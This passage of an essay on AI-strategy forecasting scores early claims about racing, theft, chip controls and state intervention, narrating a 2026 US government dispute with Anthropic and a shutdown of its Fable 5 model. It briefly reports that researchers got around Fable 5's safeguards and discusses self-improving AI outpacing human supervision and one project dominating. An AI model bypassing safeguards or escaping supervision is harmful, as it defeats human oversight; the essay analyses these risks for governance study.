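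In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dated the strongest version of the claim. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*, forecasts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI shows that it can hack critical systems by itself. Some form of government project would follow by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Aschenbrenner argued that no startup could keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon on earth. He allowed that the companies might merge more or less voluntarily, or work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, without being formally nationalised, which makes his forecast more realistic but also harder to refute.

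A reply posted on LessWrong a month later, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepted his premises about AI progress but rejected the conclusion. It argued that every tank factory depends on electricity, yet no government ever ran a secret project to take over the electricity industry. States buy such inputs on the open market and guard only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. If AI is a similar input, governments will be important customers and nothing more. One commenter pointed out that the analogy is weak because a government can keep AI from a rival by blocking access to something specific, such as the chips or stolen weights, and electricity has no equivalent.

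### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government was at first a customer of AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's model Claude ran on classified networks through the defence contractor Palantir, and US special forces used it in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic's executives learned of this, they demanded binding guarantees that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses" and argued that a private company cannot dictate how the military operates.

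Neither side gave way, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then branded the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to hostile foreign suppliers. As Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the label also prohibited defence contractors from using Claude in government work. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only shop elsewhere, but the government could also restrict other customers' use of the product.

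Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's ban because it looked like punishment for Anthropic's speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington sided with the military. It reasoned that suspending the designation would force the armed forces to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during the conflict with Iran, where Claude was part of a targeting system.

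The later rulings split the same way. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

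### The order of 12 June

While that case was in the courts, a different department, Commerce, shut down Anthropic's best products. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for vetted organisations. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to eWeek, the White House phoned Anthropic and demanded that it disable both within roughly 90 minutes. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

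American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of every user, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the case the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

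The letter cited national security without giving details, but officials and the press revealed the reason. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to eWeek, the National Security Agency then checked and confirmed the finding. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had downplayed the problem and refused to fix it.

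Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes almost all of this. According to the statement, officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic wrote that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

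The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic had conceded at launch that nobody can make safeguards impossible to bypass. The disagreement was over how much this bypass helped an attacker, and Anthropic probably had the better case. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report considered the order an overreaction. But the government never published its evidence, so its case is hard to judge.

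Talks began at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Officials were willing in principle to let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass, but the controls were still in force on 18 June. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, so the controls did not keep this class of model off the market permanently.

### China and the talks in Geneva

China's government has also acted as a gatekeeper by proposing export controls on AI hacking tools and holding back American chips that its own companies wanted. It also spends heavily. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might run a national effort, puts China's announced infrastructure investment at about $250 billion, adjusted for prices, and suggests that this could be the first decisive move towards a national superintelligence strategy. Infrastructure spending is weak evidence of such a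 strategy, since it would also make sense for a country that only wanted a stronger economy. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which build many of China's best models, are still companies, not government laboratories.

States have also begun to negotiate limits on each other. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. According to The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", the governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

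Tomasik quotes a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found no arms control agreement that had ever stopped the US from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build. If Shulman and Armstrong are right, the Geneva talks address the smaller danger, because better drones do not overturn the balance between major powers. They thought a treaty on AI capable of an intelligence explosion would be far more valuable but much harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout each country, and a state that cheated successfully could become too powerful to punish.

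### Gatekeepers more than owners

States clearly became customers for advanced AI. Predicting this deserves little credit, although the reply to Aschenbrenner was right to stress it. States also fund research, but companies pay for most of the leading work. The four Pentagon contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, about 1% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026.

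The gatekeeper prediction held up best. In 2023, Carrigan called Bostrom's expectations politically naive, partly because technology firms were already closely tied to national security. The raid in Venezuela supports him on that point. But three years later, the government took a leading commercial model away from its users in an afternoon, so Bostrom's expectation of regulation no longer looks exaggerated. The prediction would have failed if the government had left models with Mythos's hacking abilities entirely to the market.

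The early writers did not discuss one limit of this power. The order worked because Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers, and the same order could not have recalled an open-weight model. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

No government has nationalised a leading AI developer. PBS described the US government as a possible future shareholder in the industry, which is far from running it. Bostrom's condition for nationalisation is nonetheless close to being met, since American officials now use "superintelligence" in the names of rules and diplomatic talks. One likely reason governments have held back is cost, as investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The US government also got what it wanted in June with a phone call and a letter, and a state that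 can switch off a product has less need to own the company. It might still want ownership if it believed that a few months' lead would decide everything, which is the situation Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

The early writers also tended to imagine the state as a single player with a plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a less coordinated government, which put Anthropic on one list because it considered the company too dangerous for government use, and under a separate set of controls because of the danger of foreigners using it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not understand why the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while cutting off Britain from Claude. Courts, which Bostrom's passage about prompt nationalisation does not mention, ruled both for and against the Pentagon within two months.

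### Was the timing foreseen?

Early writers named triggers for state action rather than dates, and those triggers do not fit well with what happened. States published AI strategies in 2016 and 2017, well before most scientists thought superintelligence was near. They turned to coercion in 2026, but officials on 12 June were worried about hacking.

Aschenbrenner's forecast was much better. He expected a frightening demonstration, named autonomous hacking as one possibility, and predicted that the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027. Ramkumar said on PBS that the release of Mythos had changed all the conversations about regulation and ended the administration's hands-off approach. The change was sudden. On 2 June Ferguson could still write that neither the race between companies nor the one between superpowers was regulated in any meaningful sense, and the Commerce Department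 sent its letter ten days later.

Aschenbrenner's main prediction, a government project, is not due until 2028. The prediction will have failed if companies are still deciding what to build and whom to sell it to at the end of that year. He wrote after ChatGPT and Senate hearings on AI, so any success of his is weak evidence about the methods used in the early period.

### Did the warnings help bring it about?

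A friend of Tomasik's worried from the start that open discussion of an AI arms race might lead governments to take the idea seriously and begin racing sooner. Tomasik thought the risk was small, because films had already made powerful AI familiar and because governments cannot negotiate limits on something they do not understand. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US would not try to prevent it, since a foreign power might then get there first. They reached this reasoning from only a description of the technology, which suggests that governments would have done the same without prompting from researchers at Oxford.

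The case that warnings mattered is stronger for 2026. Anthropic had announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then advertised the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from accessing the same abilities. Girnus remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release. Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour.

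Anthropic's warnings probably made officials pay attention sooner. But the model could find and exploit serious flaws, and a warning from Amazon followed by a test at the National Security Agency would have alarmed the government even without Anthropic's warnings. The Pentagon dispute had a different cause. It began when Anthropic wanted two limits in a contract, and the government objected to those limits, not to any claim about how dangerous AI was.

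Another reason Tomasik spoke openly was his hope that governments with decades to think would be more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic. Shulman and Armstrong's argument had been public for 15 years when the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

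## Early claims that failed, and why these ones survived

The people who made the six claims also made many others, and six successes mean little without a count of the failures. Most of the failed claims were about how developers would build AI and how suddenly it would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) records many of them with dates. It collects a blog debate from late 2008, a live debate from June 2011 and some later papers. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

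### Simulated brains

In 2008 Hanson thought the first machine intelligence was slightly more likely to be an emulation than a program written by hand. An emulation is a human brain scanned in fine detail and simulated on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for emulation that year. Yudkowsky expected ordinary AI to come first.

Hanson wrote in 2011 that the danger from brain emulation depended on which of the necessary technologies arrived last. If it was scanning, a large consortium would probably pay for the final scan and few people would be surprised. If it was the modelling of brain cells, the timing of success would be less predictable, and if computers were already cheap by then, whoever succeeded could run many copies at once.

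Brain emulation has so far failed as a rival route to advanced AI, though nobody has shown that it is impossible. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), an essay that scores the debate claim by claim, judged emulation to be as distant as it had been in 2008, while AI had made substantial progress.

### A few good ideas in a basement

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. The target was a deadline rather than a forecast, because he thought the AI had to arrive before nanotechnology could destroy humanity. He first believed the work would take a whole industry rather than one team. By April 2001 he had added a note saying that a private research team might be enough, which made his plan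 less like what later happened.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected firmer predictions by Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he apparently expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predictions failed. He was about 20 when he made the first, and he has disavowed his work from before 2003.

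But he kept the underlying idea. In 2000 he had denied that building a seed AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". In December 2008 he wrote that a well-designed mind should do more than a human with less data and computation. He estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. In 2011 he described a team that has some deep insights and writes an AI in its basement that can reprogram itself. When asked, he said the team did not plan to publish anything along the way.

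Deep learning is fairly close to a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 ran on graphics chips, which let its developers make it far bigger, and training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips. Yudkowsky has since suggested that researchers need this much hardware only because they aren't clever enough to do without it. He could still be right, and an AI doing research might find a method that needs far less. But his prediction was badly wrong about the years since 2008, and it helps explain why the best-known early writers overlooked chips as a point of control.

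### Goals in the code

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out the "design features and cognitive architecture" that would make an AI benevolent. He did not propose typing in a list of values, and in 2008 he insisted that good programmers would never do so. Their AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, and adopt whatever had the most coherent support. Strong techniques would guarantee that its goals survived a billion rounds of self-modification. But programmers would still have to write down the procedure exactly.

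Developers now shape a trained network's behaviour with examples and human feedback, rather than writing the finished system's goals in code.

Some people at Yudkowsky's institute expected this. At an October meeting transcribed in MIRI (2013), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a safe AI would have to be designed differently from the beginning. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also there and doubted that an AI with learned parts nobody understood would necessarily be dangerous.

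Yudkowsky was willing to put a learned vision system inside a safe AI, but he didn't think anyone could add safety afterwards to a system built entirely through learning. He also doubted that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well, because becoming superintelligent would change the conditions and make earlier tests a poor guide to later behavior.

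The expectation that developers would specify an AI's goals in code has failed. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we don't yet know whether making one safe would require specifying its goals that way. Today's models mostly do what people ask, which is encouraging, but Yudkowsky was worried about superintelligence.

### The sudden jump

The most important undecided claim is that machines able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) traced it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965, before the field existed. The early strategists added that one project might achieve this alone and then dominate everyone else.

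On 10 December 2008, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's position as the claim that an AI would grow in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that this was too fast. He expected that some years of work would bring the AI to a critical point, and that it would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude, and by more once it had nanotechnology. The next day he wrote that his argument would still hold if the growth took two years.

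Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for making better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. No group seemed better placed to improve itself past all its competitors, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

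Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. Suppose each gain lets an AI make another gain *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a first gain of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If *r* is 0.9, the total approaches 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. A modest difference in *r* can therefore determine whether an AI levels off as a useful tool or keeps improving explosively, and nobody could measure *r* in 2008. Katja Grace's analysis of *Superintelligence*, which Brundage cites, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.

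Part of the claim, that AI would stay unimportant until one project took off, has already failed. AI became a huge industry first, and its leaders have had trouble staying even a few months ahead.

The rest is still unresolved, and it is more urgent than it was in 2008 because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. If *r* is above 1, the two-year version of Yudkowsky's prediction could come true, though on far more hardware than he had in mind. A lead of a few months would then matter much more, but one project would not automatically become dominant, since competitors close behind would speed up too.

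Garfinkel thinks the sudden jump was arguably the central premise of the classic arguments about AI risk, and that those arguments did not justify great confidence in it. This criticism holds even if the jump happens, because a correct forecast can still have been made with too much confidence.

### Incentives and designs

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers five of the debate's predictions relatively easy to judge, and awards three to Hanson and two to Yudkowsky. Hanson won mostly by applying ordinary economics. He observed that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible designs and then settle on a standard one, which makes improvements easier to share. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to remain so different that they could share very little. Nearly all developers instead settled on one kind of network, the transformer, and an improvement found at one company usually works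 at the others.

Hanson did worse when he favored a particular design. He praised Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world into a computer by hand, and thought anyone seriously attempting AI would want to import its contents. Yudkowsky was right to call most of it bogus. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that Hanson's view even implied that deep learning could not work, because he thought each mental skill would need its own engineering.

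The six surviving claims are mostly about incentives, secrecy and supply. A company that fears its rivals will be tempted to skip tests, and spies will want to steal its AI, whether that AI is a hand-written program, a simulated brain or a neural network. The claims that failed required knowledge that nobody had about how AI would work.

The claim about computing hardware is a partial exception. It concerns supply, but it also depended on how much hardware AI would need, which became clear only with deep learning. Yudkowsky's rejection of Cyc is a different kind of exception, because it was a correct prediction about design. But predicting that a particular approach will fail is easier than predicting which one will succeed, because most approaches to an unsolved problem fail.

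The claims about incentives also survived partly because they were vaguer, which made them harder to refute. Some of the precise ones have done badly. Several early writers expected governments to take over leading AI projects, and no government has. The 2013 racing model implied that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, but later models showed that this depends on the circumstances. But Hanson's prediction about shared designs was fairly specific and came true, so the subject of a claim probably made some difference too.

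### How much a surviving claim proves

One reader of the 2023 essay compared some successful predictions to astrology. He argued that writing something people will later read as correct is a different skill from forecasting. A prediction may never have been a forecast if its time has passed and people still disagree about whether it came true.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, describes "oracles", which answer questions, and "genies", which carry out commands. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* treats ChatGPT, and later versions of it that can take actions, as milestones Bostrom had defined. The terms are useful, but almost any successful AI would either answer questions or carry out commands.

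Under Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the research was good rather than mediocre by how much more likely good research was to produce that success. As a hypothetical example, a typical claim might survive 90% of the time if it came from good research and 80% of the time if it came from mediocre research. These numbers are invented, but they suit a claim that was hard to refute.

| What happened | Odds multiplied by | Chance the research was good, starting from 50% |
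|---|---|---|
| One easy claim survived | 1.125 | 53% |
| Five independent easy claims survived | 1.8 | 64% |
| Five survived and a sixth failed | 0.9 | 47% |
| One risky prediction came true (60% against 10%) | 6 | 86% |

About 15 easy successes would provide as much evidence as the risky one. A failed easy claim also counts heavily. In this example, easy claims fail 20% of the time in mediocre research and 10% of the time in better research, so one failure cancels nearly six easy successes.

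The next table ranks the six claims by how much they ruled out, starting with the riskiest.

| Claim | What would have refuted it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware is a point of control | Ordinary computers are enough, or China quickly replaces the restricted chips | Most of the field accepted it only in 2018 |
| States will intervene | Governments leave the most dangerous models to the market | Early writers also expected state ownership |
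| Racing erodes safety | Developers' safety policies ignore their rivals | No known accident resulted |
| Developers should expect theft | Rivals show no interest, or developers easily keep them out | No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights by a state |
| Independent actors release too much | Careless releases do no more harm where nobody reviews them | The basic formula is arithmetic and cannot fail |
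| Protective technology should come first | Nobody can change the order in which capabilities arrive | Its first application to AI was to hurry |

One sign that a claim was risky is that a well-informed person rejected it. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky disagreed with the first two claims in the table, saying that he wasn't very afraid of the government, whose AI projects had so far produced nothing, and that piles of computers would not solve the problem. By contrast, hardly anyone denied that spies would try to steal valuable technology, and Brundage found it hard to disagree with the principle of putting protective technology first.

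The bottom three claims should therefore get a multiplier close to 1.125, and the top two should get more. But credit for the hardware claim belongs mostly to the second wave, and anyone who credits the early writers for expecting state intervention should also count their forecasts of state ownership, which have not come true. The six claims are also not independent. Racing, theft and state intervention all follow from the assumption that people would come to see AI as a decisive advantage, so once people did, it was much less surprising that all three claims survived.

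### Picking winners afterwards

A risky prediction that came true loses most of its value as evidence if somebody picked it out after the fact. Suppose mediocre researchers make 20 independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. They have an 88% chance of getting at least one right, while good researchers, with a 60% chance on each prediction, are almost certain to. Someone who hears only about the best prediction should multiply the odds that the researchers are good by about 1.14, instead of 6 as they would for a single unselected prediction. A risky success chosen from 20 is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single easy one.

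People chose the six claims largely because they had held up. Garfinkel did the opposite and collected Yudkowsky's misses. He admitted that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better, but he thought his selection was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. A commenter on Garfinkel's post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, objected that the title suggested an unbiased analysis when the post listed only negative examples. The same objection applies to a list of successes like these six claims.

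A better method is to choose a document first and then score everything in it that events have tested, as the 2023 essay tried to do with the debate. Its author skimmed some passages and acknowledged he could have missed important predictions, but he could not choose to leave out the embarrassing ones. Nobody seems to have scored the early strategists as a group this way.

Counting failures can also be unfair to people who take risks. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post argued that breaking new ground naturally leads to a mixed record, and that many researchers have no comparable failures only because they never made big claims. The numbers above partly support this argument. Someone who gets one risky prediction right and another wrong still multiplies the odds by about 2.7, more than someone with five easy successes and no failures.

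A claim can also be valuable without proving much about the person who made it. In Max Daniel's 2020 discussion *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Tobias Baumann replied that the field had found no major new insights since 2015. But he thought most of the field's value came from smaller insights and from refining and spreading ideas that were not strictly new. He wrote that there is a big difference between an idea that somebody has mentioned somewhere and one that a community knows about.

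The warning about theft, for example, is weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill, yet in 2022 even Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about AI risk, had only two part-time security staff.

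## Original insight or borrowed common knowledge

All six claims built on earlier ideas. The early strategists had read about nuclear weapons, arms races, auctions and nanotechnology, and they often cited what they borrowed. Depending on the claim, they produced a new result, applied a known idea to a new field, combined scattered ideas, or spread an idea that a few people already knew.

### Drexler's shields and Joy's alternative

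The idea of putting protective technology first is old. In a book chapter on the principle, Anders Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. The Mohists tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make aggression impractical.

Its direct ancestor is Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later reference work, writers had worried about runaway self-replicating machines in every decade since the 1910s, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones. He thought attempts to stop the technology would fail, because a local ban would hand the lead to a more repressive state and a treaty would have no natural cutoff, since ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps.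 He therefore wanted the democracies to stay ahead, run dangerous experiments in tiny sealed laboratories, and use their lead to build "active shields", machines that would fight hostile replicators as white blood cells fight bacteria. He still saw a role for opponents of technology, because society would need "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until its defences were ready.

Drexler thus had both parts of differential technological development, delay and defence, 16 years before the principle was named. Bostrom acknowledged the debt in his 2002 paper, which cites Drexler for active shields and for the observation that nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no rare isotopes or large plants. Bostrom had presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped found.

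People in these circles were then debating the opposite strategy. In Wired in 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had called for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought defensive shields would arrive too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat, since an artificial immune system could attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. His model was America's decision to abandon biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty extended to other countries. It was an unfortunate example, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly broke it.

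The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. A Foresight Institute newsletter reports that in December 2001 he proposed a national programme to develop defences against all three technologies. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he told Congress that nanotechnology was not a separate field that people could relinquish.

Bostrom turned Drexler's plan for one technology into a rule for technology in general, and gave it a name that others could cite and criticise. He also seems to have been the first to use the rule to rank technologies, by asking whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first. This was a useful synthesis, but it would have surprised few people at the Foresight Institute.

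### Older theories of racing

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. A state that fears attack buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbours can't be sure of its intentions, so they buy weapons too, and everybody ends up less safe although nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If defending is easier and defensive weapons are recognisable, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Drexler wanted his shields to meet both conditions. One example was a system in space that would fire at any massive flight of missiles, whoever had launched it, and at nothing else.

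Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, applied this reasoning to AI in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 Foresight conference. He didn't use Herz's term, but he argued that separate armed forces within reach of each other could start an arms race even without any ill will, and that nanotechnology or "artificial general intelligence" (one of the first uses of that phrase) would make such a race much faster. Gubrud expected sceptical governments to hold back at first, leaving nanotechnology to support itself commercially, and he thought states would start racing when success looked about five years away. His forecast has fit AI better than nanotechnology. Bostrom cited the paper in 2002. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, had already outlined a scenario in which Japan, Europe and the United States raced each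 other, with secret military programmes on all sides.

But the security dilemma lacks the central idea of the 2013 racing model. In Herz's theory, each state is in danger from its rivals' weapons, while in the AI race a team is also in danger from its own product. Drexler had this idea as well, and he made the model's claim about racing 27 years earlier, when he wrote that the democracies needed "a lead that is comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution" and that they might panic if they felt they could lose.

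The mathematics resembles economists' work on patent races, in which several firms spend money to reach an invention first and only the winner gets the patent. Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that such firms spend too much in total, because each ignores the harm its spending does to the others. A simple contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980 shows the resemblance clearly. Each of *n* firms wins a prize with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Each then spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize's value, so together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, which is 50% with two firms and 80% with five.

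These are exactly the risks of disaster in the 2013 model for two and five bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, when *µ* = 1. The exact match is partly coincidence, and it disappears if enmity or *µ* changes. Still, an economist in 1980 would have recognised the structure, in which rivals waste safety instead of money.

The model's finding about information is a better candidate for a new result. Economists had asked what happens when competitors can watch each other, and Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that a firm that sees it is behind may give up, which ends the race. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Later models qualified this, but it was a specific and surprising claim about safety, and no earlier statement of it is known. Someone might draw from it the advice to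 guard secrets, but that advice is ancient.

By the second wave, researchers routinely borrowed from these fields. A reading list for newcomers to AI and international security (Zwetsloot, 2018) included the literature on arms races and economists' models of races and innovation.

### The curse and its relatives

In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse "a moral analogue of the winner's curse", which three engineers at an oil company had described in 1971. They also related it to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. The curse arises because the highest estimate in a growing group moves further above the truth, even as the average estimate moves closer to it.

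Scientists had met the problem in practice long before anyone named it. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear fission, in case Germany used the results to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway in March, and Szilard's attempt collapsed. An early hint of the curse also appears in work on AI strategy. Shulman and Armstrong wrote in 2011 that the lead in an arms race would probably go to the states that worried least about the risks or judged them most optimistically.

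The thresholds, which set how much more cautious each member of a group should be, are less original than they first appear. Auction theorists already knew how far a sensible bidder should lower a bid, though a bidder risks only its own money, while these agents share the outcome. The closest earlier mathematics is about juries. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer considered a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty, so a juror with doubts should treat their votes as evidence and may vote guilty too. A scientist deciding whether to publish can likewise treat the others' silence as evidence against publishing. In the same year, Andrew McLennan proved that when voters want the same thing, no voter gains by abandoning the best strategy they can share. Armstrong's 2012 theorem about the curse applies essentially the same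 logic.

The unilateralist's curse is best described as a good transfer of an existing method to new cases, with new numbers. Engineers had already warned companies about overpaying for oil, and political scientists had studied verdicts. Bostrom and colleagues saw that the same arithmetic applies to a scientist with a dangerous paper or a country that wants to cool the planet, and they proposed a rule of conduct for such cases.

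### Spies, embargoes and the bomb

The remaining claims all have precedents in the nuclear age. Soviet agents at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Historians usually credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union a year or two. Secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, took this as a sign of secret research, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

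Drexler drew the obvious lesson and doubted that the democracies could make a major breakthrough in perfect secrecy, because it would take too many people too many years. He suggested organising the work so that nobody knew more than a small part of it, as RAND's 2026 report on AI methods also recommends. The general warning about theft therefore added nothing new. The early strategists spread it more widely among people who might have to guard an AI, and in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser added the practical point about training security staff.

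Embargoes on computers have a similarly long history. From 1949 to 1994 the US and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. By the 1990s American officials were rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, much as they now rate AI chips. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the limits, so between 1996 and 2002 the US raised its main limit on civilian sales to countries such as China and Russia from 7,000 to 190,000. Officials also knew that manufacturing equipment can matter more than the products it makes. In 1987 a scandal broke out because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

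The second wave's claim about hardware applied an old policy to AI chips, and someone who knew this history could have proposed it. But it required rejecting a view that the field had held for 30 years, since the strategists' own founding texts, that AI doesn't depend on anything scarce and physical. Drexler contrasted nuclear weapons, which need certain isotopes of rare metals, with AI software, which would be "intangible". He asked how anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement wasn't close to a breakthrough. Joy wrote that dangerous ideas, unlike uranium, don't need to be mined and can be freely copied. Both were right to ask whether a technology depends on a scarce physical resource, but they got the wrong answer for AI.

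The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a state taking charge of a technology. Governments also considered international ownership of nuclear technology early on. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer helped write, proposed that nations hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. A version of it, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations that June, but the UN never adopted it.

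Even the reason Shulman and Armstrong gave for state intervention had a precedent. Drexler imagined automated engineers working a million times faster than people. He warned that with advanced AI, falling a single day behind could be fatal, and that a rival that saw a breakthrough coming might attack while it still could. But Shulman and Armstrong connected this to the problem of controlling the AI itself. They argued that a state in a hurry would give its systems more computing power, and that the systems would then act too fast for people to supervise in detail. Their argument therefore combined two older worries, one about foreign rivals and one about machines nobody can control.

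### The 2020 dispute over novelty

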